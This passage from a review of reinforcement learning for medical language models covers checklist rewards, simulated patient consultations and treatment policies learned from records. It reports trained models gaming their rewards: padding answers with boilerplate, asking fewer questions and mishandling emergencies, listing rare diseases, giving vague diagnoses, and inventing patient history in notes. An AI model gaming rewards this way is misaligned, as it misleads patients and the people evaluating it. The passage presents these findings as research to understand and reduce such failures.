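| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
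| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Completeness rose on both sets of prompts, while correctness, conciseness and relevance fell. These declines were much smaller on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell by about a quarter of a point. Among the HealthBench prompts with a clear winner under both methods, the judges preferred the trained model on 68% when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model on 57% when they didn't.

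The judges' instructions probably exaggerate the reversal. The judges had to pay special attention to false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a defensible standard for medical advice, but it favors accuracy over coverage. Judges with different instructions might forgive some errors in a fuller answer.

The reference judges are also models, and no doctor or patient compared the full answers. Mahmoud and colleagues checked how well the judges mark single criteria, using about 3,200 decisions by medical experts on other models' answers. On a measure of agreement with the experts where 100 is perfect, the reference judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong training judge 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. The weak judge was only slightly worse than the rest on ordinary answers. This makes the training results more worrying, because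 training pushes a model towards answers that its judge marks incorrectly.

### Why checklists favour long answers

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the criteria in their checklists by what the judge has to look for. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about the absence of errors or other faults carried only 8.6%. Listing every way an answer might mislead or ramble is much harder than listing what a good answer should mention.

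With such a checklist, an extra sentence may earn points and rarely loses any. A rollout that covers ten topics will usually get a higher advantage than one that covers only six of them, even if nobody asked about the other four. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Safety disclaimers improved more than any other kind of content, perhaps because a stock sentence about seeing a doctor fits almost any answer.

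One RubricHub checklist, which Yang, Guo and colleagues reproduce in full, has 16 criteria for a question that one sentence could answer. The user asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. The answer is mostly between ages 1 and 4, with a peak at 2 to 3. Some criteria reward a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical reasons, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Two others reward a brief answer that sticks to the age range, but a model can miss those points and still earn points on the other 14.

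HealthBench's criteria are better balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence, which may be why the damage was smaller there. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) acknowledges that long answers can raise HealthBench scores without making a model safer or more useful. The effect doesn't depend on training. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models were told to answer concisely, normally or in detail. The median answer grew from 506 to 1,905 characters for one model and from 824 to 2,519 for the other, and both models' scores rose with length.

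Longer answers also contain more mistakes. When the trained model met more of the presence criteria on a prompt, its answers tended to contain more factual claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), while the share of claims that were wrong barely changed (−0.01). If 5% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 55 claims has a 94% chance.

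For a worried patient, the order and amount of information can matter as much as its accuracy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes only "My baby has a fever." A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, after training on RubricHub checklists, replied with 10,890 characters, or roughly 1,800 words. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The first requires that advice to seek emergency care not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from getting help. The second requires the reply to ask for the missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation. In another of the model's replies, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters, and a frightened user might well stop reading before then.

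### Better judges and earlier stopping

The most obvious remedy is a stronger judge, which helps a good deal. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. Cost is an obstacle because the judge has to mark every rollout, and Yang, Guo and colleagues put the price of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini. Even a stronger judge can't deduct points for a fault the checklist doesn't cover.

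Stopping earlier would have saved the weak-judge model from its decline on HealthBench, but the training score gave no sign of when to stop, because it kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the checklist, let it write answers, and then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the checklist:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, checklist})\big]$$

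The logarithms are averages per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers unaided. In the weak-judge medical run, it peaked at step 250, as did the reference judges' scores. With the checklist in its prompt, the untrained model could already score 75 out of 100 with the reference judges, while the trained model never got above about 38 without it.

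Stopping training early helps less when the checklist has gaps, because the damage can begin almost at once. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model's score on physicians' criteria it had not trained on fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

### Changing the criteria during training

If a fixed checklist gives the model a fixed target, changing the criteria should make shortcuts less effective. Yang, Guo and colleagues randomly leave out some criteria at each step, omitting the same ones for every rollout in a group so that the rewards remain comparable. When they left out about half, Claude's score on HealthBench Hard averaged 30.1 late in training, compared with 28.2 with the full checklist. The peak scores were almost equal, at 31.5 with criteria left out and 31.2 with the full checklist. The method therefore mainly slows the decline after the peak,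 and stopping the full-checklist run at its peak would have worked about as well.

The gains from MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon's method of revising criteria between training stages, seem to depend on making those revisions as training proceeds. A new model trained with the finished checklists from the start scored 9.0 on the accuracy part of HealthBench Hard, barely above the untrained model and well below the full method's 13.0. This result and the one from *Rubric Dropout* both come from single training runs, so chance could account for part of the differences.

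### Penalising length

OpenAI now applies its length adjustment when it reports HealthBench results. The deduction per 500 extra characters is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on the full HealthBench and 3.92 on HealthBench Hard. On the hard subset, a model whose answers average 4,000 characters would lose almost 16 points, more than many of the gains developers report from training. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* claims that KMed-31B has the highest HealthBench Hard score in its comparison, but makes clear that this applies only to unadjusted scores.

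Developers can also tune answers to suit a length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system made of several cooperating models and tests which answer length scores best on HealthBench Professional. Answers under 2,000 characters scored worst because they left out required points, and above 5,000 characters the penalty outweighed the extra credit. The paper then told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler while keeping doses and warning signs. This may well have improved the answers, but the paper chose the range to suit the benchmark's scoring.

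Shorter answers aren't necessarily better, either. Health-SCORE made answers shorter, but Yang and colleagues concede that it still leaves room for other shortcuts, such as repeated stock phrases. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the maximum length during training made answers 42% shorter but raised the score on the physicians' criteria by only about a point.

### Making the important criteria count

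*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem mainly to adding up the points. A model that misses the decision that matters can make up the lost points by meeting easier criteria. For example, a car-accident victim with neck and abdominal pain needs to hear that the pain calls for an urgent examination. The checklist for this prompt has 32 criteria worth 233 points, and a reply could omit the urgent advice and still earn most of the points.

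The proposed alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the reply meets everything in it. In the accident case, one group worth 59 points covers recognising an emergency. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as presenting the situation as not urgent. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. The first score uses HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, and the second uses the physicians' general criteria for good answers:

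| Training | HealthBench | Physicians' general criteria | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary checklist | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Ordinary checklist, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Ordinary checklist plus one criterion on fit | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
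| ProRubric plus the criterion on fit | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

The criterion on fit covers whether the reply answers the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. Adding it helped about as much as grouping the existing criteria, and doing both helped more. This supports both Mahmoud and colleagues' view that checklists omit important faults and the objection to adding up points. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria while still adding up the points didn't help.

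None of these versions regained the untrained model's score on the physicians' general criteria. With the ordinary checklist, the score fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, but by only 8 with a model related to the training judge. The score fell with every judge.

Imitation did better than any of the reinforcement learning. When the same model learned from example answers, each chosen from six for its checklist score, its score on the physicians' general criteria rose to 66.3 and its HealthBench score rose about as much as with ProRubric, but its MedQA score fell by 5.7 points. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, imitation was the weakest method, and the quality of the examples may explain the difference. The better result here suggests that using checklists to choose among finished answers is safer than training a model to score well on them for hundreds of steps.

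A checklist score can rise without answers becoming longer or less accurate, as OpenAI's recent models show. Between GPT-5.5 Instant and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the unadjusted score on HealthBench Hard rose from 21.3 to 27.1, while the average answer shrank from 1,794 to 1,450 characters. Factual errors fell by roughly 60% on separate sets of difficult prompts, one of which covered medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI doesn't say which changes in training produced these gains.

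## What does the model learn when it must question the patient first?

A checklist for a single reply tests only how the model responds to what the patient has already said. In a consultation, the model has to ask for most of the facts and decide when it knows enough to act. Exam questions give it no practice at this because they already include the findings. By contrast, members of the public in the Oxford experiment with chatbots often left out important details.

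*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall et al., 2026) describes a simulated patient whose lips have swollen overnight. She recently started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause dangerous swelling, but she is instructed to mention only "a blood pressure pill" unless the doctor asks for its name. Suppose a model asks her ten questions, learns the drug's name from the eighth, and makes the right diagnosis. If only the diagnosis is rewarded, GRPO gives every token in the dialogue the same advantage, so training reinforces the other nine questions as strongly as the one that revealed the drug. Comparing many dialogues helps with this credit assignment problem, because useless questions turn up in failures as well as successes, but it takes a lot of samples. The model may also find an easier way to raise its reward, such as asking fewer questions.

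### A small charge for every question

Murphy and Saenz built tasks simple enough to measure what training does to the questioning. In their diagnostic task, a patient has chest or abdominal pain, and the simulator hides how serious the problem is. The model can ask about any of 18 findings, and the simulator replies that each is present or absent. The model then chooses one of five actions, which range from routine evaluation to emergency treatment. The reward is

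$$R = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n$$

where $U(\mu, a)$ is the value of action $a$ for a patient with severity $\mu$, taken from a table that Murphy and Saenz wrote, and $n$ is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90 earns 0.81 if the model asked three questions first. Because they know every probability in the simulator, they can also calculate the ideal strategy, which asks 3.9 questions on average.

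They trained the small MedGemma-4B on 300 simulated cases and tested it on 60 others. The table includes two variations on the training that come up below:

| Training | Average value | Value on high-risk cases | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Final outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Outcome plus credit for information | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Asking and acting trained separately, best point | 0.329 | 0.248 | 4.4 |
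| Asking and acting trained separately, end of training | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

Training on the outcome alone raised the average value by 0.034, but about three-fifths of that gain came from asking fewer questions (0.7 fewer, at a penalty of 0.03 each, is about 0.02). Value on high-risk cases fell. In one of these cases, the patient has abdominal pain that needs emergency treatment. The ideal strategy is to ask four questions and treat the emergency, which scores 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which scored 0.17.

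Asking fewer questions can raise the model's average reward even if it then mishandles every emergency, because only two of the 60 test cases are high-risk. Dropping two questions from every case adds 3.60 to the total reward. Admitting both high-risk patients instead of treating them as emergencies loses 0.75 each, or 1.50, if both cases are scored like the abdominal case. If the other decisions stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.035.

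These penalties make one mishandled emergency as bad as 25 extra questions, a trade-off few doctors would accept. But they can't fully explain the model's behaviour, because the ideal strategy under the same penalties still asks nearly four questions. The model learned a shortcut that did better than its starting point but much worse than the ideal strategy.

### Credit for information

Murphy and Saenz then added a reward for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's severity. They measured uncertainty by entropy, $H = -\sum_s p_s \ln p_s$, where $p_s$ is the probability of severity level $s$ given the answers so far. The training reward becomes

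$$R_{\text{train}} = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_t (H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy after question $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the credit. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be at moderate or high risk, and one answer makes high risk 90% likely. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value used in the diagnostic task, the question earns about 0.07, more than twice its cost. Repeating the question earns nothing and still costs 0.03. The test score leaves out this credit, so the model can't do better on the test just by collecting it.

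The average value rose to 0.313. On high-risk cases it was 0.157, almost exactly what it had been before any training, so the credit prevented the damage but added no improvement. The clearest benefit was on the 35 moderate cases, where the share with at least one of 12 attempts close to the ideal result was 67%, compared with 38% after outcome-only training. The model still asked only about half as many questions as the ideal strategy.

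The credit changes which dialogues score higher in GRPO, but it doesn't identify which question mattered. Murphy and Saenz sum it over the whole dialogue, so all the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end. Two dialogues with the same questions in a different order therefore get the same credit, and every token in a dialogue still shares one advantage.

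The formula can also penalise a good question. If a patient is 95% likely to be at low risk, and an answer raises the chance of an emergency to 50%, entropy rises and the formula deducts about 0.10. Later questions can recover this loss by resolving the uncertainty, but a model that stops there has lost reward for discovering something important. Murphy and Saenz suggest rewarding a question for its chance of changing the decision instead, which would avoid the problem.

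The size of the credit needs tuning for each task. In a task about the dose of a blood-thinning drug, the ideal strategy asks 2.8 questions. The trained model asked 1.2 with $\lambda = 0.03$, 2.7 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 4.1 with $\lambda = 0.2$, which was the setting that had worked for diagnosis. Even at 0.1, where the number of questions was about right, the trained model's average value was slightly below the untrained model's.

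The last two rows of the table come from training the model with separate updates for gathering information and choosing an action. This gave the best high-risk result, but Murphy and Saenz used the test cases to choose the point in training at which that result was measured. By the end of training, the advantage had disappeared, but the model still asked the extra questions, many of them to patients with nothing seriously wrong.

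### When the model already asks careful questions

Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples before reinforcement learning. Murphy and Saenz tested whether this protects good habits when patients ask to refill a prescription and the model may need to check for kidney problems or side effects. Fine-tuning on example dialogues raised the value on high-risk cases from 0.151 to 0.195 but lowered the average from 0.386 to 0.318, largely because the model questioned low-risk patients too much.

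Outcome-only reinforcement learning then raised the average to 0.431 but cut the high-risk value to 0.032, well below that of the untrained model. The number of questions fell from 2.8 to 1.3. Credit for information hardly helped, with an average of 0.415 and a high-risk value of 0.043. A developer who looked only at the average would have called both runs a success. Looking only at the best of 12 attempts would have led to the same conclusion, because at least one attempt for every high-risk patient was still close to ideal.

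Reinforcement learning didn't reliably repair gaps in the fine-tuning examples either. When Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk examples for the diagnostic task, the model averaged 0.337 overall but −0.285 on high-risk cases. Further training with credit for information raised the high-risk average to 0.092 but lowered the overall average to 0.236. When they removed all the high-risk examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no instances of that choice to reward.

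The experiments show convincingly that a rising average can hide worse questioning, but not how often this happens in larger systems. The diagnostic test has two high-risk patients, so one of them could account for the fall from 0.160 to 0.098. The refill test has seven, but Murphy and Saenz ran that experiment once. Their patients are synthetic and never give a vague answer, no clinician has validated the table of values, and the model is small.

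### Paying for questions and tests

DoctorAgent-RL, by contrast, rewards the model for asking questions. In *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to question a patient played by another copy of the same model. The doctor model earns 1 point for each question the patient answers and loses 2 for each one the patient refuses. It can earn up to 10 more for its diagnosis and advice, depending on how many words they share with the reference answers. Ten answered questions are therefore worth as much as a perfect diagnosis with perfect advice, whether or not the answers were useful. A limit on the number of turns, which varies at random during training, restricts how many points the model can earn this way. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since it gives no credit for synonyms.

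The method still worked better than imitation. The model trained only with supervised fine-tuning asked the most questions and scored 6.5% lower for diagnosis and advice. The one trained only with reinforcement learning asked the fewest and scored 5.5% lower. Feng and colleagues also had 20 real patients consult the finished model about their own health, and its diagnosis matched exactly for 14 of them (70%). With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88%, and they report no comparison with the untrained model.

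A process reward can judge each question on its merits instead of paying a flat rate. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor-R1*, had a judge model score every turn for eight qualities, including safety, information gathering and empathy. An unsafe turn gets −1 however well it does on the rest. The final diagnosis brings a separate reward of 1, 0.5 or 0. To find out what the turn-by-turn scores contributed, they trained a version without them and compared the models on MAQuE, a test of medical consultations over several turns:

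| Measure | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Without the reward for each turn | Doctor-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| Coverage of relevant information | 33.5 | 36.1 | 38.5 |
| Empathy | 43.2 | 63.2 | 93.8 |

Diagnostic accuracy rose with the extra reward, so in this case better conversation didn't make the diagnoses worse. The model seems to have learned more about how to talk to the patient than about what to ask. Empathy, which the reward measured directly, changed by far the most, while coverage rose by only 2.4 points. GPT-4.1 scored 46.0 on coverage with no such training.

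Some of the missing facts come from tests rather than from the patient. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a model on pathology cases. It reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue under the microscope, lists possible diagnoses in order, and requests further tests. If the correct diagnosis is in position $i$ on a list of $k$, the reward is

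$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 0.8$, the setting for this first stage, and three candidates, the model earns 0.73 for ranking the correct diagnosis first, 0.21 for ranking it second and 0.06 for ranking it third. It gets a bonus of 0.1 if its tests could tell the candidates apart. The bonus rewards the reason for ordering a test, whatever the result. But the bonus is small, and the formula has no penalty for ordering too many tests.

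The model also learned to exploit the reward by adding rare diseases to every list in case one was right, and by giving diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. Hua and colleagues responded with a penalty and a check for vagueness. Many case reports list diseases that the original doctors considered and rejected, and a diagnosis that also fits most of those is too vague to count. They report that their 7-billion-parameter model included the right diagnosis in its first list more often than much larger reasoning models did, and was about as accurate on the final diagnosis.

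### Scoring the whole consultation

ResidencyRL, which Google published in August 2026, works on a much larger scale. Gemini 3.5 Flash conducts a text consultation of up to 60 turns, then submits a diagnosis, a level of urgency, a management plan and notes. Training drew on about 57,000 simulated cases. Some patients hide a crucial fact until the doctor asks for it, and in the adversarial cases they also play down dangerous symptoms or push for unsafe treatment. Another Gemini model grades the transcript and documents, and the grades form a single reward:

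$$R = 3\left(\frac{3}{9}M + \frac{2}{9}D + \frac{1}{9}(H + C + N + S)\right) - P$$

The letters stand for management, diagnosis, history-taking, communication, notes and conversational style, each scored from 0 to 1. $P$ is the sum of the penalties, capped at 3. Inventing clinical information adds 2 points, and recommending a dangerous treatment adds 3. Missing a red flag (a warning sign of something serious) also adds 3 in the adversarial cases.

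This reward is still one number for a whole consultation, so GRPO still can't attribute it to particular questions. Unlike an outcome reward, it depends on how the model reached its answer. A lucky guess after one question loses marks for history-taking, and a missed red flag can cancel all the other marks. There is no penalty for asking questions during the first 30 turns, after which a small one starts to grow. During training, the typical consultation lengthened from about 18 turns to 23, whereas the models that Murphy and Saenz trained on the final outcome alone learned to ask fewer questions.

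Liévin and colleagues tested the model on 200 new adversarial cases:

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good list of diagnoses, including the right one | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Recommended something contraindicated | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The rate of missed red flags fell by 31%, though the model still missed one in almost a third of these deliberately difficult cases. On ordinary cases, the diagnostic figure rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%. The same program generated the training and test cases, and the same grading system scored both. Liévin and colleagues therefore see these results mainly as a sign that the model learned what the reward measured.

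The physicians' judgements are better evidence. They compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model had conducted each one, and preferred the trained model overall in 87.6%. Both models used prompts and tools that experts had tuned for the original model, so the setup didn't favour the trained one. The physicians preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7% of pairs. For empathy and tone, they rated 62% of pairs as ties, preferring the trained model in 29.9% and the original in 8.2%. In one case, a patient had symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The original model quickly advised emergency care, which was defensible, but then made up a medical history for its notes. The trained model asked about the patient's risk factors.

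The improvement looks more modest on outside tests. CRAFT-MD presents the same cases as a full written description and as a conversation in which the model has to ask for the facts. With free-text answers, training raised accuracy from 81.3% to 84.5% on the full descriptions and from 58.1% to 62.8% in conversation. The gap between the two formats therefore narrowed only from 23.2 to 21.7 points, and much of the improvement also appeared when the model didn't need to ask questions. Accuracy on two sets of cases from another benchmark, AgentClinic, rose by 4.2 and 6.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

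ResidencyRL shows that reinforcement learning can lead a strong model to ask more thorough questions, but not that the broad reward was the reason. Its model was far more capable than MedGemma-4B to begin with, and Liévin and colleagues don't report a version trained with a reward for the diagnosis alone.

### Simulated patients and real ones

All these systems learned from simulated patients or simulated test results. ResidencyRL's patients differ in personality, medical knowledge and patience. One with little medical knowledge might call atenolol "the little white heart pill". The patients answer in fewer than about 50 words, and if the doctor asks several questions at once, they answer only the first. Physicians judged 99 of 100 consultations realistic.

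A simulated conversation can seem realistic and still be easier than a real one. The woman with swollen lips knows the name of her pill and gives it as soon as the doctor asks properly, while a real patient may have forgotten it or get it wrong. Hua and colleagues' simulator has access to the true diagnosis when it makes up a test result, so its results may point to the answer more reliably than real ones would. They drop some uncertain results at random to imitate failed tests. Feng and colleagues checked whether their patient model volunteered facts too readily, but concede that it can't reproduce the changing emotions and inconsistent accounts of real people. In their system and in ResidencyRL, the same underlying model plays both doctor and patient, so the doctor may learn to phrase questions in ways that suit that model.

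*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) is a rare test of a medical chatbot with real patients. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients chatted with Google's AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the analysis covers the 98 who went on to see a doctor. This version of AMIE was a general Gemini 2.5 model with elaborate prompts and no medical fine-tuning, so the study doesn't test reinforcement learning on consultations. But the developers had refined the prompts partly on simulated patients, and the study shows how well they worked with real ones.

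AMIE did fairly well. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and less costly. The supervising physicians had to add or correct a few things. Brodeur and colleagues mention three occasions, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six, including one made-up statement.

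The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. The clinic sent AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses to the doctors before the appointments, and most of those who answered the survey had read them. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so that diagnosis could partly reflect AMIE's suggestions. The study had no control group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

Real patients caused problems that a simulator wouldn't. A simulated patient's complaint is fixed from the start, but two real patients wanted help with something other than the reason on their booking. Their concerns were related to pregnancy and mental health, which the study excluded, so their chats didn't count. Another twelve people couldn't complete the study because of technical problems or departures from the protocol. Older patients often needed long chats because they typed slowly and had many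 medicines and conditions to describe.

The study also left out emergencies, people whose main language wasn't English and anyone who could only type on a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but about half of the participants were under 50. These exclusions were sensible for a first trial, but they removed many of the patients who would be hardest to question.

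Patients and physicians both gave most of the conversations good ratings, but on the criteria they shared, the physicians who read the transcripts tended to give higher ratings than the patients who had taken part. The judge models used to train Doctor-R1 and ResidencyRL also work from transcripts, so they may score conversations too highly.

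## Why is care over months harder to reward than a single decision?

A judge can grade a consultation as soon as it ends. But in a long illness, the effect of advice given in March may not be visible until December, after many other decisions and events have affected the result.

### One patient over a year

The man described earlier has newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, smokes, works nights and dislikes needles. His doctor follows his progress with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months. In this invented example, his January result is 9.0%, the target is below 7%, and the doctor prescribes metformin. In April the result is 8.1%, and the doctor adds a second tablet. In July it has barely changed, at 8.0%, because he often forgets the second tablet on night shifts. He doesn't mention this, and the doctor raises the metformin dose. In September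 he moves to day shifts, and in December the result is 6.8%.

Suppose a model had made these decisions and earned a reward of 1 for a December result below 7%. Every decision would get the same credit, including the higher dose in July, which may have done nothing. The questions in a single consultation pose the same credit assignment problem, but here the change of shift may also have helped more than any of the model's decisions.

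Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, separate medical actions, such as adding a drug, from operational ones, such as booking a blood test or chasing a missed appointment. A good prescription can't lower a patient's blood sugar if the patient never collects it, so a reward based only on the final result can't distinguish it from a poor prescription.

GRPO also needs several rollouts for the same prompt, and this man lives through the year only once. A developer could compare different patients instead. But if adding the second tablet in April raises the chance of reaching the target by December from 50% to 60%, a randomised trial needs nearly 400 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By contrast, AlphaMed's training on exam questions scored about 154,000 answers without a year's wait for any of them.

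### Judging a plan that nobody tried

Because experiments on this scale are slow and may be unethical, researchers have long tried to learn treatment policies from medical records. A policy is a rule for choosing a treatment based on a patient's condition. The records cover patients treated under their doctors' policy, and researchers want to know how those patients would have fared under a different one. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey of the field, calls this off-policy evaluation.

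The usual approach is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_n$ is patient $n$'s outcome. For each decision, the probability of the recorded treatment $a_t$ in condition $s_t$ under the new policy is divided by its probability under the doctors' policy, and the weight $w_n$ is the product of these ratios. If the new policy always picks the same treatment for a given condition, the weight is zero whenever even one recorded treatment differs from the policy's choice.

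If the doctors made the recommended choice 40% of the time at each of the diabetic man's four reviews, only 2.6% of similar patients would match the recommendations all four times, and each would count as 39 people. With 1,000 records, the estimate would depend on about 26 patients. If one of them had a bad year instead of a good one, the estimate would move by almost 4 percentage points. With 12 monthly decisions, only about one patient in 60,000 would match every time.

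Long sequences of decisions are also hard to evaluate with real data. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, their policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment throughout. Their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

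One standard estimate ranked a policy of never giving these treatments above all the others, including the doctors' own. For that policy, the estimate counted only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. The learned policy made a similar mistake when it recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of them had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured the option with no recorded bad outcomes. In diabetes, doctors often start insulin when the disease is already advanced, so a careless analysis could make insulin look harmful.

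Researchers can adjust for severity if the records measure it. But as Gottesman and colleagues point out, no statistical test can confirm that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. For example, the diabetic man's records would not show the tablets he forgot to take.

The best-known policy learned from records is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It was also for sepsis, and its reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. According to Singh and colleagues, later analysis found that its apparent advantage over doctors was partly an artefact of the off-policy evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, still regard such records as very valuable. They advise researchers to stay close to what doctors already do and to look for the best decisions doctors have actually made.

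*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes another approach, in which researchers build a model of the patient from the records and test policies on it. They can then simulate the same patient's year many times, as GRPO requires. But the simulated response to a treatment that doctors rarely gave is a guess, and training may lead the policy towards treatments that work better in the simulation than in real patients.

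### Rewarding agreement with the record

A simpler solution is to treat the doctor's recorded decision as the correct answer. A program can then check the model's answer and reward it immediately. But this rewards the model for copying the doctor, so the model also learns the doctor's mistakes. In July, the doctor decided to raise the diabetic man's metformin dose. A model that left the dose alone and asked whether he was taking his tablets would get no reward.

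This reward can even exaggerate doctors' habits. Suppose doctors leave the prescription unchanged for 60% of patients like him and add a drug for the other 40%. A model that never adds a drug gets an average reward of 0.6, while one that copies the doctors' 60–40 split at random gets only 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²). Training therefore favours never adding a drug, even if the 40% who got one did better.

*Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes a liver cancer model whose reward covers survival prediction as well as guideline-consistent treatment. A survival prediction is easy to check once the record shows how long the patient lived. However, the record only shows survival on the treatment the patient received, and a model could predict that well without being able to predict whether another treatment would have added a year.

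### HbA1c as a reward

A blood test avoids copying the doctor and arrives long before a heart attack or kidney failure would. Sun, Bee and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward around HbA1c and applied it to the records of 189,520 patients in Singapore. For blood sugar drugs, the reward at each visit was

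$$r = \mathrm{sgn}(7 - \text{HbA1c}) - 2\,L - 4\,F\,C$$

The first term is +1 if HbA1c is below 7% three to six months later and −1 if it is above. $L$ is 1 if the patient has an episode of low blood sugar in the next six months. $F$ is 1 only at the patient's last visit. At that visit, $C$ is 1 if the patient has had a complication or died and −1 if not.

The extra terms show that Sun and colleagues didn't consider HbA1c sufficient, but the formula still produces some odd trade-offs. A fall from 11% to 7.1% scores −1, the same as no fall at all, while a fall from 7.1% to 6.9% gains two points. Reaching the target with an episode of low blood sugar also scores −1, the same as missing it safely, though a man who drives home after a night shift might strongly prefer missing the target to having low blood sugar at the wheel.

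Long-term health also counts for little early on, because the algorithm multiplies future rewards by 0.9 for each visit ahead. At the first of 24 visits, the final 4 points are worth about 0.35, compared with 1 for the next blood test. The policy chooses only drugs and doses, so it can't be rewarded for helping the man stop smoking, which might do more for his health than a slightly lower HbA1c.

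The policy's recommendation matched the doctor's blood sugar prescription at 43.3% of visits. The odds of good control afterwards were 1.73 times as high when they matched. Sun and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, but the model's inputs did not include whether patients took their tablets. If doctors tend to hold back a recommended drug from patients who struggle to take the ones they have, matching prescriptions will be associated with better control even if the drug has no benefit. The policy also ranked only drugs already selected using guidelines and expert experience, so part of the benefit may come from following guidelines.

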